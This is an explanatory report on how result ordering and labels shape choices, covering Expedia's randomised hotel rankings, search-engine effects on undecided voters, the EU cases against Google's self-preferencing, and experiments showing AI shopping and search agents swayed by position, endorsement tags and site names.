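Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia ran an experiment that showed some users hotels in its usual order and others in a random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, a dissertation later published as a journal article, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, about 31% of which had random lists. The average search returned 27 hotels, and users clicked on an average hotel about 4% of the time.

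In the random lists, hotels in the top five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels in position 21 or below, after adjusting for differences such as price and star rating. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

A hotel's position in the list had no detectable effect on whether people who clicked on it went on to buy. The estimates in the online appendix to Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* imply that moving a hotel down 20 places lowers the odds of a click by about 62%. The same move changes the odds that a click leads to a purchase by less than 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% lower to 7% higher.

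Order still affected purchases. The odds of a click were 5.6 times as high for a hotel in first place as for one in last place, and the odds of a purchase were 5.5 times as high. The purchase figure is rough because the random lists led to only 3,930 purchases, but the two numbers are close, which fits the model. Order influenced what people bought by influencing what they opened. Being first gave no further advantage to a hotel that people opened and disliked.

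In Expedia's usual order, by contrast, a click on the first hotel was also 8 percentage points more likely to end in a purchase than a click on the last. The random lists suggest that this was because Expedia put the hotels people wanted near the top. Without those lists, the difference could be mistaken for evidence that a high position persuades people to buy.

Ursu also examined why people click less on hotels further down the list. Expedia often reserved the fifth slot for an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel, which moved the fifth-ranked hotel to the sixth slot. That hotel was then about 2 percentage points less likely to get a click, even though its rank among the hotels had not changed. This suggests that people were saving effort rather than judging hotels by their rank. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the estimate was only marginally significant before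 adjusting for hotel characteristics, and some users may have clicked on the advertisement, but the data did not record those clicks.

The effect was modest in money terms. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each place down the list costs a user the equivalent of $1.92 on average, for hotels that charged about $160 a night. The dissertation's estimate was $2.64. Earlier studies that didn't randomize the order of lists had estimates as high as $35. A few dollars can still decide which of several similar hotels a user books, and the cost adds up over 20 places.

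The Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, so people who saw a random list and gave up are missing. Expedia also oversampled searches that ended in a purchase, so the data can't be used to compare total sales under the two orderings. The data also omit users who sorted or filtered the results, who might be harder to steer by default order. In a separate set of searches for Manhattan hotels on another travel site, only 23% of searches led to a click, and users sorted or filtered in 32%.

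A ranking that serves users can also raise the intermediary's revenue. Ursu simulated a ranking based on each hotel's estimated value to users and compared it with Expedia's. In the simulation, users gained $28.69 on average, at least 40% of it from less searching, and the site's revenue rose by up to 4.59%. These results come from one model, which leaves out incentives from unequal commissions and ownership.

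Some options gain more from position than others. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* found that a low position hurts higher-class hotels more than lower-class ones, while hotels with poor customer ratings are more likely to benefit from appearing at the top of the screen. Promotion may therefore most help the hotels that an independent adviser would be least likely to promote. In the study's randomised experiments, letting users customise the ranking led to more clicks but fewer purchases and less revenue for the search engine. An intermediary could therefore have a commercial reason to keep control of the order even if its ranking is honest.

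Opening another hotel's page takes a person time, and Ursu's results suggest that the top positions get most of their advantage from saving people this effort. An AI agent can open a page with much less effort, although it may favour early options for other reasons. A travel agent in 1982 could already see a flight's times and fare on the screen and had no separate page to open before booking, so the Expedia result can't show that travel agents who read the whole screen ignored the order.

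### Search results and votes

People can check the price and photographs on a hotel's page, but political search results may be harder to judge because the pages people read help to form the opinions they would judge them by. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results influences voters, using five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

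Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they preferred. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but in different orders. Some participants saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring an opponent, and a control group saw a mixture. In the early experiments, Americans judged candidates from an Australian election, whom they knew little about. The participants in the last experiment were Indian voters, recruited during the 2014 general election.

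*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* reports that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The percentage is relative to the favoured candidate's starting support. If that support rose from 50 people in 100 before searching to 60 afterwards, the shift would be 20%, although only 10 people in 100 changed sides.

Epstein and Robertson used such shifts to estimate which elections a biased search engine could decide. Suppose 80% of voters search online, and 10% of those are undecided and evenly split. These undecided searchers are 8% of all voters, so they give each candidate 4% of the total vote. A 20% shift would raise the favoured candidate's share from this group to 4.8% and cut the rival's to 3.2%, turning a tied election into a win by 1.6 percentage points.

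The calculation assumes that the laboratory effect carries over to a real campaign. Participants searched once, on an unfamiliar search engine, and gave their answers immediately afterwards. Real voters also hear from friends, news outlets and the campaigns themselves, and may have days or weeks to forget what they read. The American participants also had no stake in an Australian election. The Indian experiment avoids this last problem because its participants were real voters in a current campaign, but it measured stated preferences, not votes.

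Epstein treats the single search as a reason for more concern. He stressed in ProMarket that preferences shifted by up to 80% in some groups after just one search. Real voters search many times, and the effects of repeated exposure to the same bias could add up. Each exposure could also have less effect than the last, or voters could come across other information. An experiment with only one session can't show which of these happens.

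The same researchers have replicated the basic result. In *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2016) repeated the work and tested ways to suppress the effect. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) lists another close replication by Epstein's group, on whether biased results can change opinions on any subject. These studies make it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but they are less useful for ruling out a flaw in the design because the same group ran them with similar methods.

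Google responded in 2015 that it had an interest in delivering unbiased results because its reputation depends on users' trust, Smithsonian Magazine reported. But this incentive depends on users noticing the bias. Epstein and Robertson could mask a biased ranking, for example by placing a page that favoured the other candidate near the top. Participants then showed no awareness of the manipulation, but their preferences still shifted.

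## What did the European cases against Google Search establish?

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has twice found that Google favoured its own services in search results. It fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and €460 million in July 2026. The first decision applied general competition law and drew on evidence that rivals had lost traffic. The second applied the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. That decision needed no evidence of harm. Neither decision depended on showing that people had ended up with worse products.

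### The Google Shopping case

Google Shopping compares offers for a product from several merchants. Rival comparison sites relied on Google to send them visitors. The Commission began its case in 2010, as Kirkwood recounts in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026). The 2017 decision covered 13 national markets, according to the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025).

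Google favoured its own comparison service in two ways. It showed that service's results in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page. Its algorithms for ranking ordinary results also pushed rival comparison sites down, partly because those sites had little original content, but Google did not apply these algorithms to its own service. Like Apollo's preference for single-airline connections, the rule demoting sites with little original content named no competitor but mostly hurt the owner's rivals.

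In its 2017 announcement, the Commission reported that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. These figures don't separate the effect of position from that of quality, but the Commission also had evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Quality can't explain that loss, because the result was the same.

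Traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany since the favouring began in each country. Traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany. The drops are better evidence than the growth, because a young service in a growing market would have gained visitors anyway, but it is hard to explain innocently why a rival would lose most of its visitors at once.

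Google appealed and lost. In 2021, the EU General Court found no objective justification for Google's conduct and held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the conduct (*Judgment of the General Court*). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the fine in September 2024. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping Case* (2024), the Court of Justice repeated that no general rule stops a dominant company from favouring its own services.

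Favouring becomes unlawful under competition law when it departs from "competition on the merits", which roughly means competing through better or cheaper products, and is capable of restricting competition. Three circumstances counted against Google: comparison sites depended heavily on its traffic, users focused on the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost.

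The parties still dispute whether the favouring ended. Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that the favouring had ended, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. A month later, a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna Technologies and found that the abuse had never stopped, according to *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* on the marketing news site PPC Land.

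### The three-part test under Article 6(5)

Article 6(5) of the DMA bans gatekeepers outright from treating their own services better than similar third-party services in ranking, or in the crawling and indexing done for that ranking. The Commission does not have to show dominance or special circumstances to enforce this ban. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

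The duty has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) finds that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has not complied. PPC Land, which gives a detailed account of the 153-page text, sets out the test that the Commission applied to each service:

1. Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from or additional to Google Search, and ranks it in the search results, embeds it in them or displays it beside them.
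2. Third parties offer similar services, which Google Search also ranks.
3. Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

The first part requires distinguishing a search result from a separate service. The Commission starts from the legal definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box on the results page can fall outside that definition because of what people can do with it, such as filter and compare hotel offers with a view to booking, or translate a phrase. It can also fall outside because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports box mainly with data licensed from selected providers, so the box is not the product of a search across websites.

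The Commission found nine such services. Six respond to searches that could lead to a purchase or a visit. They are Google Maps and the services for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places. The other three provide translations, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that Alphabet wrote.

A third party's service is "similar" if it performs the same kinds of task with the same kinds of function. Users need not see the two services as substitutes, although that is the usual test in competition cases. The website of the French sports newspaper L'Équipe can therefore be similar to Google's sports box even if few readers would replace one with the other.

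"Ranking" covers every form of relative prominence. The Commission considered how often a service appears, how much information comes with it, whether it has pictures or a featured box, and what users can do with it on the page. For hotel searches, Google's own unit has a map that users can drag and filter, above a list of up to four places to stay. Elsewhere on the page, users can pick dates and the number of guests. Rival services have no comparable link to their own maps. A rival could be the first ordinary result and still be much less prominent than Google.

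Google gave rivals some access to its boxes. But the Commission held that Alphabet does not treat rivals equally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to gain the same prominence. This requirement makes them suppliers to the service they compete with.

Only comparison shopping services can bid for slots in Google's box of product advertisements, so a merchant has to give its offers to one of them. Google Shopping bids in the same auctions. Almost all the winning advertisements link to the merchant rather than to the comparison service that placed the bid. A rival service can therefore win the auction and pay Google for the click while the shopper compares products in Google's box and never visits the rival's site. Rivals can also advertise their sites as a whole, but those advertisements appear only after the shopper clicks a button marked "Comparison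 Sites".

### Why the Commission did not have to prove harm

Alphabet objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival services, suppliers or users. The Commission answered that it had no duty to look for any. Under recital 11 of the DMA, the rules apply regardless of a gatekeeper's actual, potential or presumed effects on competition in a given market. The DMA's article on fines lists gravity, duration and recurrence as factors, but not effects. The Commission added that lower prominence may itself disadvantage services that more people would otherwise have seen.

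The DMA also changes what each side has to show. Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper to ensure compliance and demonstrate that its measures are effective. The Commission still had to establish the three parts of the test, but Alphabet could not succeed just by pointing to gaps in the evidence about what its changes had achieved.

This approach should make cases quicker, although this one took almost 28 months from the opening of the investigation, compared with the DMA's 12-month timeline. It also means the Commission established only that Google gave its own services more prominence, not that an independent adviser would have put a rival first. The decision does not rule out that Google's hotel or flight service was the best, in which case putting it first could have helped users. A breach of Article 6(5) is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment but weaker evidence of steering.

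The Commission set the fine at about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide annual turnover, or roughly 11 hours of revenue. The legal maximum was 10%, or about €35.6 billion. The fine was low partly because the decision was among the first under the DMA. The law does not tie the fine to what Google gained from favouring itself, so the gain could be much larger than the fine.

If Alphabet does not comply with the order to stop, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On 2025 figures that is about €49 million a day, so ten days at the maximum rate would cost more than the fine.

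### Alphabet's arguments and the Commission's answers

Alphabet's main defence was that its boxes are search results. The DMA defines search results as information in any format, so a direct answer or a set of hotel offers can qualify. On this reading, the phrase about searching all websites determines which services count as search engines without restricting what they may return. Alphabet also pointed out that no search engine shows every kind of website for every query, and that search engines and comparison services have always overlapped because both connect users with suppliers.

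Alphabet also argued that crawling the web misses a lot of recent and non-text data, so a good search engine needs feeds and licensed sources as well. This is a serious point, because Chen and colleagues found AI search services using stored pages, which can be too old to give tonight's price for a hotel room.

The Commission agreed that a search result can take any format, but not that this made the boxes part of the search engine. In its view, a box's purpose depends on its tasks and functions. Google can keep a sports box that uses licensed data, provided that it gives similar services equal treatment. But this condition places a legal burden on using licensed data, which may be more accurate than crawled data.

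Alphabet also argued that a service is separate only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed data on users' expectations and behaviour to show this. The Commission replied that it could assess purpose objectively from the service's functions, without surveys.

The law's wording gives each side some support. Recital 51, which the European Commission quoted when it opened the case, refers to groups of results that "certain end users" regard or use as separate from the search engine. That makes users' views relevant, as Alphabet argued. But the phrase requires only some users to see the results this way, and many people would probably regard a flight comparison box as more than a search result.

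Alphabet also wanted a narrower meaning of "similar", limited to services that users treat as alternatives. The Commission answered that the DMA has a different aim from competition law and that its drafters had deliberately avoided the concepts used to define markets.

On the fine, Alphabet cited earlier competition cases in which the Commission had imposed no fine or a low one because the legal issue was new. The Commission distinguished each case. In one, for example, the infringement had already ended, and in another, national courts had disagreed about the law. The Commission found that Alphabet had been at least negligent and "could not have been unaware" of the breach. In June 2024, Alphabet had suggested that it could meet the concerns by removing designs that seemed to benefit a separate Alphabet service.

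Alphabet also complained about access to the evidence. The Commission said that Alphabet's advisers had received non-confidential versions of every document behind its preliminary findings and had spent about two weeks in a data room with the file. The Commission withheld its correspondence with British and American authorities.

Auer, quoted in the think tank ICLE's *EU's €890 Million Google Fines Double Down on the DMA's Failures*, argues more broadly that search engines cannot be neutral about relevance, placement or presentation because those choices define the product. On this view, the regulator can only replace Google's judgment with its own. That is true of ranking in general, but it is a weaker objection to this decision because the Commission did not prescribe a ranking. It let Alphabet choose between giving similar services the same prominence as its own and removing that prominence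 from its own services.

### Google's changes in September 2026

Google had made one round of changes before the decision, in March 2024, when it removed its Flights module and added sections for airlines and flight comparison sites (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, *Who benefits from Google’s SERP?*, 2026). Alphabet maintained in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026 that its March 2024 measures were enough.

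The European Commission credited Google with "substantial progress towards compliance" even as it fined the company. Its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that Google had begun testing further changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results. The Commission did not count these tests in its decision because it assessed what was in force.

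Google introduced a new layout on 8 September, about two weeks before the 60-day deadline. One specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top of the page, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a carousel of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still determines the order.

Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that Google called its revamp of European search results the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. Google said tests with millions of Europeans had shown high dissatisfaction, with people having to retype their queries. It also said its earlier changes had cut free traffic for direct bookings to European businesses by 30%.

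These claims may be right, but all the figures come from Google and nobody outside the company can check them, as Stanciuc points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (2026). A 30% fall in direct traffic also doesn't necessarily mean 30% fewer bookings, since some customers may have booked the same hotels through a comparison site. And Google chose this layout when it could have offered rivals the same features instead of removing some of its own, although that might have been harder to build or less profitable.

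A coalition from the rail, airline and hospitality sectors shares Google's concern about direct sellers. On the day of the decision, it warned that Google's solutions could favour online intermediaries over companies' own offers. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the rail association CER, welcomed the finding of a breach but called for fair visibility for direct suppliers. The test does leave a gap here, because Google could treat all hotel comparison sites equally and still list a hotel's own, cheaper offer below them. Travellers would then see several other intermediaries favoured instead of one.

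Rivals claim that Google continued to favour itself after the deadline. The Initiative for Neutral Search, an alliance of more than 150 companies, associations and civil society groups, recorded search results on 26 September and compared them with examples from the decision. Januschewsky (2026), in *Google Self-Preferencing*, summarises what it found:

- Google's paid shopping box still appeared, and no rival comparison service could get an equivalent format.
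- A search for things to do in Brussels still produced Google's own carousel of travel advertisements at the top.
- Google still showed sports results, translations, weather and financial data in its own highlighted boxes above other sites.

The initiative includes Google's competitors and documented only a few boxes. But anyone in the EU could repeat the searches, and Januschewsky still found the travel advertisements on 30 September. The nine services in the decision do not include weather or financial data, so those boxes are weaker evidence of a breach than the shopping box.

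The travel advertisements are harder to judge. Skift's *GetYourGuide Shows European Commission How Google Should Fix Its Travel Ads* (2025) reports that the tour-booking company GetYourGuide had complained about them well before the decision, and that Google replied that the DMA does not prohibit helpful advertising formats. As far as Januschewsky could find, the Commission had not publicly responded to the missed deadline by the end of September.

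Google said in July that it was considering appealing the fine. On 29 September, it announced an appeal against separate orders to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reported. Appealing the search decision would not suspend Google's duty to comply with it.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. In July, the Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both and that talks would continue, but it gave no timetable. In a case about an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court interpreted the concept of a separate product narrowly, while acknowledging that it is unsettled whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

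Under the Commission's two routes to a "distinct service", the ban might apply to AI Mode for some queries but not others. A summary of crawled web pages that answers a question about history looks like a search result in another format. But if AI Mode compares running shoes using merchants' product feeds and lets the user buy a pair, it has both of the features that made the shopping box a separate service.

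The UK's fair-ranking rule covers how Google ranks ordinary results relative to its generative AI features, according to the *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes* from the CMA, the UK competition authority. But the rule excludes paid content and the design of other search features, which were central to the EU case.

### Applying the test when an AI agent reads the results

An agent that receives results as text sees no large pictures or coloured boxes. Most of the Commission's idea of prominence still has an equivalent:

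| Form of prominence | For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the intermediary's box appears | How often its offers enter the candidate set |
| Amount of information | Prices, ratings and delivery costs beside an offer | The data fields returned with an offer |
| Display features | Pictures and featured boxes | Little, unless the agent reads screenshots |
| Engagement | Filters, maps and booking buttons | Functions the agent can call to check stock or place an order |

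Suppose the company that runs the discovery layer in the baker's case also owns Supplier 4. The layer returns the four cheapest suppliers in the right order, but includes a price, a delivery date and an ordering function only for Supplier 4. A person who checked only the order of the results would see nothing wrong. Under the Commission's reading of "ranking", the extra information and the ordering function make Supplier 4 more prominent.

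The reasoning about forced partnership also carries over, and it applies whether or not results appear on a screen. If the layer gave the other suppliers an ordering function only after they joined its payment service, partnership would be a condition of equal treatment. The layer's operator would then need to justify that condition, perhaps by showing that it prevents fraud. The DMA's text doesn't depend on a screen either. Article 6(5) covers the earlier stages of indexing and crawling, and recital 52 bans preferential treatment by "legal, commercial or technical means".

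Other parts fit less well. The second part of the test assumes that the gatekeeper also ranks third parties' services, so a tool registry that lists only its owner's tools might not meet it. The first part depends on identifying a separate service in or beside the results, which is harder when an agent returns a single answer or a completed order. Article 6(5) also binds only gatekeepers, and its ban on favouring covers only their own services. If an independent Supplier 4 paid a higher commission, the baker would lose the same $150, but any challenge would have to rely on the vaguer duty to rank on fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

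The kind of traffic evidence used in *Google Shopping* would also be less useful. An agent can reject a supplier after reading a short extract, or read a stored copy of its page, so the supplier's visitor numbers may not reflect how often agents considered it. A case under general competition law would instead need evidence of how agents choose. In *Google Shopping*, the courts relied on people's tendency to focus on the first few results, and a regulator could not assume the same of software. Under the DMA, the Commission could find a breach without testing any agents, even if the favoured feature was a picture that agents never see.

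## Do AI agents follow the order and labels they are given?

AI agents respond to the order of a list, but which position helps most depends on the model. They also respond strongly to a platform's endorsement, while a "sponsored" label usually counts against a product. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), which tested how agents choose between products placed at random in a mock online shop called ACES.

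### Eight products on a page

In each test, the agent saw a page of eight products, in two rows of four, and had to buy one. The tests covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with about 500 pages for each. The products in a category stayed the same, but their positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews varied randomly from page to page. Some products also received a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining" tag at random. The agent was told to buy a good product of that type and could decide for itself what mattered.

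The main results are for three 2025 models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave each product $j$ a score $U_j$, which adds up the effects of its row, column, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The agent then buys product $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being bought by $e^{1.224} \approx 3.4$ compared with the place directly below. If all eight products were otherwise equally attractive, the top row would get $3.4/(3.4+1)$, or about 77%, of purchases instead of half. The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

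Columns matter too. If position had no effect, each of the eight places would get 12.5% of purchases. The estimates imply these shares instead:

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

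The top left corner is by far the best place for a product when GPT-4.1 is shopping, but slightly worse than average when Claude Sonnet 4 is. An intermediary that wanted to promote one product as strongly as possible would therefore need to know which model was shopping.

The agent received all eight products at once, so the effort of opening more pages doesn't explain why position affected its choices. Ursu's hotel data suggested that people favour the top of a list mainly to save that effort. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list of the same data, as a shopping protocol might supply it, so the effect isn't just a result of how models read screenshots. For Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of a purchase were 7.5 times as high for the first product as for the eighth, and for GPT-4.1 they were 2.9 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third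 product, with odds twice those of the eighth.

Agents did much better when one product was clearly the best. In a separate test, the eight products were identical except that one cost 10% less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always bought the cheaper one, and GPT-4.1 missed it about 1% of the time. The choice model above would have predicted that Claude Sonnet 4 buys it only about one time in seven. The 77% figure therefore applies when an agent has to weigh products with different strengths, and would not hold when the products are identical except that one is clearly cheaper.

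Models missed small differences in quality more often. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15%. Models sometimes explained such mistakes by dismissing a better price or rating as a display error, or by preferring the "standard" one.

### Endorsements and advertising labels

The "Overall Pick" tag had a large effect, even though the researchers assigned it at random and it said nothing about quality. This table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time:

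| Tag and format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" on a page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Overall Pick" in a text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| "Sponsored" on a page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" in a text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

Trusting an endorsement can be sensible, since a real platform may know which products buyers return. But the agent can't see how the platform awards endorsements. If the platform gave them to its own products or sold them, the agent would respond in the same way.

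The "Sponsored" tag can make an advertisement backfire, though on a page a good position usually offsets the tag's effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top and adding the tag triples its odds of being chosen. For GPT-4.1 in a text list, the tag lowers the odds more than first place raises them, so a sponsored product in first place has only about half the odds of the same product in last place without the tag.

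An intermediary that sells positions to reach agents like these would earn more if it left the label off. Many already seem to do so, judging by how few of the advertisements collected by Pouryousef and colleagues had one. Requiring every intermediary to pass on the label would give agents information they use, but it could also lead an agent to reject a sponsored product that was the best for the user.

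Sellers often label products "Only X Remaining" to hurry people into buying. The label had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

Sellers can also influence agents through the text of their listings. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's title in each category, using only the product's real features. The new titles raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had large effects. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and only about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

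### Telling the agent what to do

The simplest remedy for position effects would be to tell the agent to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues tried this in September 2025, and also tried adding that the user was price-sensitive. The estimates imply these shares for the top row when products are equally attractive:

| Model | Usual instructions | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position" and price-sensitive user |
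|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced the effect of position on its choices. Telling it what the user cared about reduced the effect more, probably because a clear goal leaves fewer cases where the options seem about equally good and position can tip the choice. Stating the user's priorities also left the "Overall Pick" tag with almost no effect on the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

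The baker in the earlier example never mentioned price. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 is choosing between Supplier 1, at $1,000, and Supplier 4, at $1,150, which has an endorsement. If the two listings are otherwise equally attractive and equally well placed, the estimates imply odds of

$$e^{1.060} \times 1.15^{-1.623} \approx 2.3$$

in favour of Supplier 4, so the agent would choose it about 70% of the time. With the instruction about price, that falls to about 31%. These figures are only illustrative, because ACES did not include cardboard boxes. The baker would also still lose $150 in nearly a third of cases, and no instruction would help if the discovery layer left Supplier 1 out.

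### When the agent has to search

An agent doing research first sees a page of results and decides which to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of those results affects the agent's final answer. They ran ten models on questions about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from memory.

One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results had three short documents. One gave the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, another gave a wrong answer, Maren Morrow, and the third was irrelevant. Each model answered 200 questions like this twice, once with the correct document above the wrong one and once with the two swapped. The agent could make three tool calls, including searches and opening documents.

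Putting the wrong document first made the wrong answer detectably more common in nine of the ten models. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Z.AI's GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. It was 26 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that the effect could have gone in either direction.

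Order mattered much less when the agent did not have to search. Xiao and Yu also put all five relevant documents into the prompt in full, with either a right or a wrong document first. The order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. In the tenth, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the effect was 7.5 points.

The amount of evidence also differed, so these results don't establish that searching itself makes agents sensitive to order. Of the five documents, three supported the correct answer and two the wrong one, so an agent that had them all could go with the majority. An agent that searched once and opened both conflicting documents had one source for each name, so order may have acted as a tiebreaker. That would also fit the ACES results, in which order affected choices between products with different strengths but agents rarely missed a clear bargain.

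### Errors before and after opening the right document

A wrong document in first place can mislead an agent in two ways. The agent may stop before it opens the correct document, or it may open the correct document and still give the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu separated these cases by looking at the trials in which the wrong document came first:

| Model | Opened the correct document | Wrong answers after opening it | Wrong answers without opening it |
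|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 200 trials | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 of 199 | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the correct document, but it opened it in fewer than a third of trials. Making an agent like this open more results might improve its performance. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in two-thirds of them, so making it read more would probably help little. Some of these percentages come from very few trials. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol left the correct document unopened only seven times.

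Another weakness of the comparison is that each agent chose whether to open the document, so the trials in which it did may have differed in other ways from those in which it didn't. The search results also showed the first nine words of each document, which often revealed part of the answer, so an agent could have seen the correct name without opening anything.

A related experiment suggests that reading more opposing evidence does not always make an agent more accurate. The user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Some agents were also told to look for evidence against their leading answer. With that instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 opened hardly any more opposing evidence, but its accuracy rose by 30 points. Developers would therefore need to check final answers as well as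 how many pages an agent opens.

Many agents also declined to choose between the two names. Non-answers made up 3% of responses from Claude Opus 5 and 89% from GLM-5. GLM-5 showed the smallest effect partly because Xiao and Yu counted non-answers as not adopting the wrong answer. When the wrong document came first and GLM-5 did choose a name, it nearly always chose the wrong one. With one source on each side, declining to answer was often the most reasonable response, but a shopping agent usually has to pick something.

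The documents in this experiment were also very short, typically 17 or 18 words, and each invented world contained only 19 to 29 of them. On the open web, an agent with a larger budget could check more sources but would also find more irrelevant and copied material. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold there.

### Preferences for familiar names

Nearly every search result carries another label, the name of the site it comes from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested how this label affects agents, using 12 models and 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents searched the live web and received up to ten results at a time.

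A site might do well because it has better products or ranks higher, so the researchers controlled for both. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from, and the researchers compared results that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others. For example, they selected Walmart's products 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average site. Ten of the models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The models largely agreed. Of the 12 sites that appeared most often, only 2 were preferred by one model and avoided by another, so a site at a disadvantage with one agent will probably be at a disadvantage with others.

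These preferences can leave users with worse options. Song and colleagues examined pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse result 68% of the time in the median case. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

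The clearest evidence that the name itself matters comes from an experiment by Song and colleagues, who swapped the web addresses shown with two results but kept their titles and content fixed. Products gained 19 to 65 percentage points when they appeared under a preferred site's address instead of an avoided one's. The gains were smaller for hotels (2.5 to 24 points) and academic papers (9 to 21 points).

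If agents prefer an intermediary's well-regarded brand, they will choose its own offers more often, even from an honestly ranked list. This wouldn't count as steering, because the bias is in the agent, but the user would still be worse off.

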